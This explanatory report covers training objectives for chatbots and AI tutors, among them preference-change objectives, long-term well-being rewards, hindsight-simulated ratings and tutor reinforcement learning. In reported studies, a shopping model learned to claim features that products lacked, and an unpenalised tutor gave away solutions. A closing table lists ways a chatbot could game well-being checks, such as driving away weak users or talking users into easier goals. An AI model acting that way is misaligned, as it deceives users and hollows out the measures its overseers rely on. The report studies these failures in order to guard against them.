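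Someone outside the conversation might judge the chatbot's responses better than the user. A writing teacher who reads the exchange is less exposed to its flattery and has seen what happens to students who stop drafting for themselves, but would still need to know what this user wants. Heath considers recommendation a good fit for MONA's short horizon but says the central difficulty is building approval that reflects "genuine user value" instead of engagement. With a short horizon, the system also won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. MONA's designers think current systems probably don't need the method.

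### Which version of the user should keep score?

A user who oversees her own chatbot may judge it differently in March and in June. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for a person whose judgements can change, including the real-time and myopic rewards already described. The other six are below. R(a | θ) is again the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a, and the formulas omit the outside state.

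| Objective | What the system maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(aₜ given θ₀), the scores of the person at the start | Can hold her to old preferences, and can still change her |
| Final reward | Σ R(aₜ given θ_H), the scores of the person at the end | Rewards any influence that makes her approve afterwards |
| Natural-shift reward | Scores averaged over the states she might have been in without the system | Gives up on improving on her natural development, and can still change her |
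| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ given θₜ), using only policies that leave her development unchanged | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(aₜ given θ*), the scores of one "correct" state | Someone has to choose θ*, and the system may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no version of her finds worse than having no system | Any one version of her can block a change |

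An assistant scored only by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, even though the new preferences never count. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. His initial preferences still favor that life, so the objective rewards the assistant for motivating him.

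Suppose that the ambitious Derek scores each step of encouragement at 10 and being left alone at 0. Over ten steps, the initial-reward objective gives 100 for constant encouragement and 0 for leaving him alone. The assistant therefore turns him into a poet and keeps him one, although Derek, once changed, scores the last nine steps at −90 in total. His preferences change as a side effect of the life he originally wanted, not because the assistant is trying to get better scores from the new ones.

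Some people would accept Derek's bargain, and an ambition can be worth years of unhappiness. The example still shows that fixing the scores at the start doesn't prevent influence. Natural-shift reward gives the same result, since without the assistant, Derek would have stayed ambitious without becoming a poet. Privileged reward does too if the developer decides that the ambitious Derek is right.

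Initial reward can also lock people into the preferences they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may sincerely say he still wants them. A chatbot that learned what a user wanted during her worst week at work could keep offering the same reassurance long after she stopped needing it.

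### Improvements that every version of the user accepts

ParetoUD, one of the two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence under strict conditions. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every state the person could reach gives it at least as high a total score as having no system:

Score of the policy given θ ≥ score of no system given θ, for every θ

The developer picks a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

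Here is an invented example with two versions of the user, one independent and one dependent on the chatbot:

| Policy | Independent user's score | Dependent user's score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | −50 |
| Fixes typing errors | 10 | −20 |
| Fixes errors and explains the changes | 20 | −10 |
| Writes every email | −5 | 40 |

The chatbot that writes every email fails because the independent user would rather have no chatbot. Both versions of her prefer the chatbot that explains its changes to the other remaining one, so ParetoUD selects it. The dependent user can block little here, since she scores having no chatbot so low that almost any help is an improvement. The independent user's veto is therefore the one that matters, which is what most people worried about dependence would want.

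The protection disappears if the independent user likes convenience. If she gave a score of 30 to having every email written for her, both versions of her would prefer that policy to all the others, and ParetoUD would select it even though it makes her dependent. She might enjoy each email and still not want to become someone who can't write one, but the framework has no direct way for her to score a change in herself. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people score such changes.

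In other cases the veto is too strong. Natural Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories as worse than being left alone, so the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. The payoffs are the same for Diana's AI trainer, so it may not nudge her to exercise. Constrained real-time reward also rules out the nudge, because it would change how her state develops.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow influence people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. They conclude this even though they assume the developer knows every version of the person and how she changes from one to another, which no company does.

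Carroll and colleagues' evidence consists of small examples built to make each objective fail. These show that none of the eight objectives is safe to use everywhere, but not that all of them would fail in a particular product. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of whose wishes count. Similarly, the makers of a writing assistant could list the changes their users are most likely to go through, such as losing practice or gaining confidence, and check how each objective would treat those changes. They would then have to decide for themselves which changes are harmful.

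## Long-term rewards for learning, skill and healthy reliance

Good help is sometimes unwelcome at first. Someone who asks a writing coach for a finished email and gets questions about the draft instead may rate the coach poorly that day but be grateful months later. A reward that stops at the end of the turn would miss that gratitude.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. The chatbot tells her that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but over several weeks such answers can keep her from looking honestly at the relationship. Ratings of single turns don't capture this harm, but a reward that depended on whether she later wished she had looked sooner could.

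### An opt-in mode and its safeguards

Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary approval as the goal for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where users can quickly judge the result. For personal advice, they want providers to offer at least one widely available mode, trained and tested for long-term well-being, that users can switch on. Users would also pick a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them.

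The proposed training signals take different amounts of effort to produce. The easiest is a score for single replies, based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The hardest is a comparison of whole conversations, based on how much people later regret them.

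A middle option is to use a model that predicts the outcome from a partial conversation. The developer can then reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. If the predicted chance of a good outcome goes from 50% to 45% and then to 70%, the two replies receive −5 and +25 points. These rewards add up to the overall change, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the prediction and later lowering it again. This helps with credit assignment, but the developer still has to choose which outcome to predict.

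A chatbot trained for people's well-being could also become preachy or push its developer's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues propose several safeguards against this:

- The provider states what the mode aims for.
- When the chatbot disagrees with the user, it briefly explains why, using evidence or her own stated goals.
- She can overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode.
- Someone audits the defaults and labels, which can steer people even when the mode is optional.

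Follow-up questions, asked days or weeks later, would be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. Providers would use the answers to evaluate the mode before training on them.

Letting users overrule the chatbot protects them best, but it also weakens the limits they set for themselves. In the earlier example, Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. An override would let her cancel that instruction when the craving came. This is probably the right choice for a commercial product, although a coach who gives in whenever someone insists is less useful. An optional mode may also fail to reach the people whom flattery harms most, since they may not want a chatbot that challenges them, so the reward used to train the default mode would still matter for them.

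### Serve, hook or teach

A longer horizon helps only if the developer measures the right thing. In the earlier example, a chatbot that serves the user gets five visits a week, while one that hooks her gets three a week for three weeks and then seven. Suppose a third policy, "teach", makes her write her own drafts and then gives her feedback on them. She finds this tiresome and visits three times a week for the first three weeks. After that, she needs less help and visits four times a week.

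Suppose also that serving is worth 5 a week to her, and teaching is worth 3 a week at first. From the fourth week, teaching is worth 9 a week, because she also benefits from the emails she now writes well by herself. Over H weeks, if H is at least 3, teaching earns:

Visits = 9 + 4(H − 3) = 4H − 3

Value to her = 9 + 9(H − 3) = 9H − 18

| Weeks | Serve: visits, and value to her | Hook: visits | Teach: visits | Teach: value to her |
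|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 27 |
| 12 | 60 | 72 | 45 | 90 |
| 52 | 260 | 352 | 205 | 450 |

A reward for visits never favours teaching over serving, because teaching brings fewer visits in every week. A longer horizon widens the gap, from 6 visits after three weeks to 55 after a year. A reward for the user's benefit favours teaching from week 5 onward.

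That reward must also cover a long enough period. Up to week 4, writing her emails for her gives her more total benefit than teaching her to write them. If the reward covers all future weeks but discounts later ones, teaching comes out ahead only when the discount factor is above about 0.69 per week, or 0.949 per day. A company that measured her benefit perfectly but used a daily discount factor of 0.9 would still train its chatbot to write her emails for her.

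### What people can do without the assistant

Researchers can measure the benefit of teaching by testing people without the assistant. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some classes practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Others used a version that had the solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes but gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without help.

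Three later trials used adults or university students:

- Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without it.
- Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. They also ran a trial on reading comprehension.
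- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as carbon capture and write an essay. Some could use ChatGPT.

The table compares people who had an assistant with those who did not:

| Trial | With the assistant | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
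| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Practice scores 127% higher | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | No significant time saving | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions trial | More problems solved | 71% of problems solved, against 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Better essays | Test scores 7.2 points higher at once and 3.9 points higher a week later |

The 17% figure for the Turkish students is a relative drop, while the one for the programmers is a difference in percentage points. The students scored 5.4 points below a control average of 32 out of 100. The programmers averaged 50% instead of 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, so their gap was much larger.

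In their first fractions trial, Liu and colleagues found a larger gap, 57% against 74%. But they had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass that filter. The second trial excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to six points.

The trials may conflict partly because their participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their performance would affect their pay. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how many problems they solved. People who expect a test have more reason to ask for an explanation than people who want to finish quickly.

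How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In the second fractions trial, participants who mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted for students who used ChatGPT as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Among the programmers, average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86% across six patterns of use, but only two to seven people followed each pattern.

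These comparisons can't establish that asking for answers caused the harm, because people chose how to use the assistant, a concern raised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments. The Turkish trial gives stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned classes to the plain chatbot or the one with hints. But the hints version also had correct solutions, while the plain chatbot was right only about half the time. Still, the researchers found that students' habit of asking for answers explained the harm better than the chatbot's mistakes did.

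A company that rewarded practice scores would have preferred the plain chatbot to no chatbot, although it left students worse off. Asking students wouldn't have corrected this, because those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with hints thought they had done better on the exam than they had. This weakens the hope that users will foresee slow benefits and reward them at once. But in Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately.

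All four trials were short, and only Contractor and Reyes retested people after a week. The trials' results support measuring performance without the assistant, but they give little evidence of how months of daily assistant use affect a skill.

### Judging advice after its results

Developers can also wait until people have seen the results of advice before asking them to rate it. Until then, a user has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot's answer shapes her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid a real wait by simulating the results. In their shopping example, training works like this:

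1. A simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models.
2. She buys one of them or none.
3. A second model simulates what happens next, such as her discovery that the television lacks 8K.
4. She rates the chatbot with this knowledge, and training favours the advice that she prefers.

Liang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on immediate ratings. They scored a purchase −1 if it didn't meet the customer's need and up to 1 if it did, with higher scores for cheaper choices. Buying nothing scored 0. When trained on immediate ratings, one Llama model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases averaged −0.71 because it had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When it was trained on simulated results, satisfaction averaged only 0.41, but purchases averaged 0.18.

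They then tested another pair of trained models with 200 people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have missed the difference. But only buyers learned how a purchase turned out or could return a product, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would cause no recorded regret. Discouraging purchases can't explain the whole improvement, because if no one bought anything, the average value would be 0, not 0.43.

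The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the small chatbot model itself to simulate results, purchases still averaged 0.12. The simulator's input leaves out what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by lying to her. The chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

Simulated results also have to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps misjudges the difference between two policies by at most:

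γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a daily discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100. Stopping after 90 days could leave an error of up to about 40. The actual error may be much smaller, but this bound alone wouldn't justify stopping then.

Hindsight corrects a user's beliefs about what happened, but the theory treats her preferences as fixed. Hindsight would help if a chatbot praised her angry email and her manager then reacted badly, but not with Bob, who is happy to have become a conspiracy theorist. It also wouldn't detect that the user with the difficult manager had fallen out of practice at writing emails, unless the simulation included her trying to write one alone in June.

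### Rewarding a tutor for a student's success

Tutoring seems to offer a clearer outcome, because a student either can or can't solve a problem afterwards. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewards replies that teach well and make a simulated student's next answer more likely to be correct. It calls for tests with real students and for rewards based on longer-term learning.

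Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, reward a tutor for the whole conversation. One language model teaches another to solve a maths problem, and the student model then attempts the problem several times. AI judges also check whether the tutor gave away the answer or taught badly. The reward is:

reward = share of correct attempts − λ if any judge objects

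The penalty λ (lambda) had a large effect:

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor mostly told the student the solution. The student model was tested after the conversation but could still see it and copy from it. With the penalty, if the judges always notice, giving away the answer increases the tutor's reward only when it raises the share of correct attempts by more than λ. If they notice half the time, the gain only has to exceed λ/2.

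Even the best-behaved tutor in this experiment taught only a simulated student, which retried the same problem and didn't change between conversations. The results therefore can't show lasting learning. A better test would give the student a new problem without access to the conversation.

Training with simulated students can also reward bad teaching. In *StudentSim* (2026), a chess tutor's reward depended on how good a move the simulated student chose after reading its advice. When GPT-5.4 played the student, the trained tutor made more serious factual errors than one without reinforcement learning. A strong model can probably find a good move despite bad advice, so the reward does little to discourage bad advice. A simulator trained to behave like real students produced a better tutor, according to competitive players who rated the advice without knowing which tutor wrote it. Their ratings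 did not measure whether anyone's chess improved.

*PEARL* (2026) also treats poor simulation of students as a bottleneck. Its simulator models a student's knowledge and ability to learn, and its reward covers correctness, teaching and emotional support over the whole conversation.

The best evidence from real students comes from a system that chooses practice problems rather than what a chatbot says. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues estimate a student's mastery from her attempts at problems and her chats with an AI tutor. Their system simulates many sequences of problems, finds the one with the best predicted performance, and gives her the first problem in it. In a five-month Python course in Taipei, the researchers randomly assigned students to this method or to a fixed order of problems. Both groups used the same chatbot.

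Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given the adaptive method scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. This is good evidence that a system can plan towards a learning goal and benefit real people.

The students who gained also spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounted for almost the whole gain, though the researchers couldn't randomly assign effort. Engagement and learning rose together here, unlike in the "teach" example, but they don't always. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, those with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately. A company therefore can't assume that more activity means either more or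 less learning.

### A test for healthy reliance

Some users only want a task done, so a company could ask the user with the difficult manager in March which tasks she wants to be able to do herself. It could then call her reliance healthy if she passes three checks in June:

- **Performance alone.** On those tasks, she does at least as well without the chatbot as similar people whom the company randomly assigned to wait for access.
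- **Regret.** Once she knows what came of the chatbot's advice, she would mostly follow it again.
- **Return after a break.** After several weeks without it, when she has found another way to manage, she still chooses to go back.

No single check is enough. A dependent user might be glad to return after a break but write worse emails without the chatbot. Another user might still write well unaided but regret taking advice that damaged a friendship.

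Tests without the assistant matter because work done with it can hide a lack of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that two people with very different abilities can produce the same AI-assisted work. It suggests that holding contests without AI helps to tell them apart, though it did not randomly assign anyone to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they later did alone.

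### How a chatbot could game the checks

Once a developer trains on these checks or on similar measures, the chatbot could raise its score without helping the user:

| Reward | How to raise it without helping |
|---|---|
| Performance alone | Drill the tested task and neglect other skills, or drive away weak users before the test |
| Low regret | Advise doing nothing, since people rarely learn what they missed, or persuade them that a bad result was unavoidable |
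| Return after a break | Make the user unable to manage without the chatbot, or leave her with an unfinished story |
| Progress towards the user's goals | Talk her into easier goals |
| Judges' approval of the teaching | Ask questions that sound like teaching but give away the answer |

Driving away weak users can raise the average test score even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 50 users would score 80 on a test without help and 50 would score 40, for an average of 60. If half the weaker users give up before the test, the average rises to about 67. The company can avoid this by testing everyone it gave access to, including those who left.

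It can also use tasks the chatbot hasn't seen, and hide the conversation while the user works. To measure regret, it should follow up on advice against acting as well as advice to act. For example, a user whom the chatbot advised not to apply for a job could later see who got it and judge whether she should have applied.

Requiring all three checks makes some of these tricks useless. A chatbot that makes the user helpless may bring her back after a break, but it will lower her score when she works alone. Talking her into easier goals is harder to catch, because she could then meet those goals alone, regret nothing and return willingly.

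Holding her to the goals she named in March would ignore any good reasons she may have had for dropping one. ParetoUD requires every version of her to accept a change, so her March self could veto that choice. The company would learn more by comparing users with people still waiting for access. If 30% of chatbot users give up on becoming better writers and only 10% of people on the waiting list do, the chatbot has probably changed what some users want. The company would then have to ask users who gave up the goal why they did, preferably through someone who doesn't work on the chatbot.
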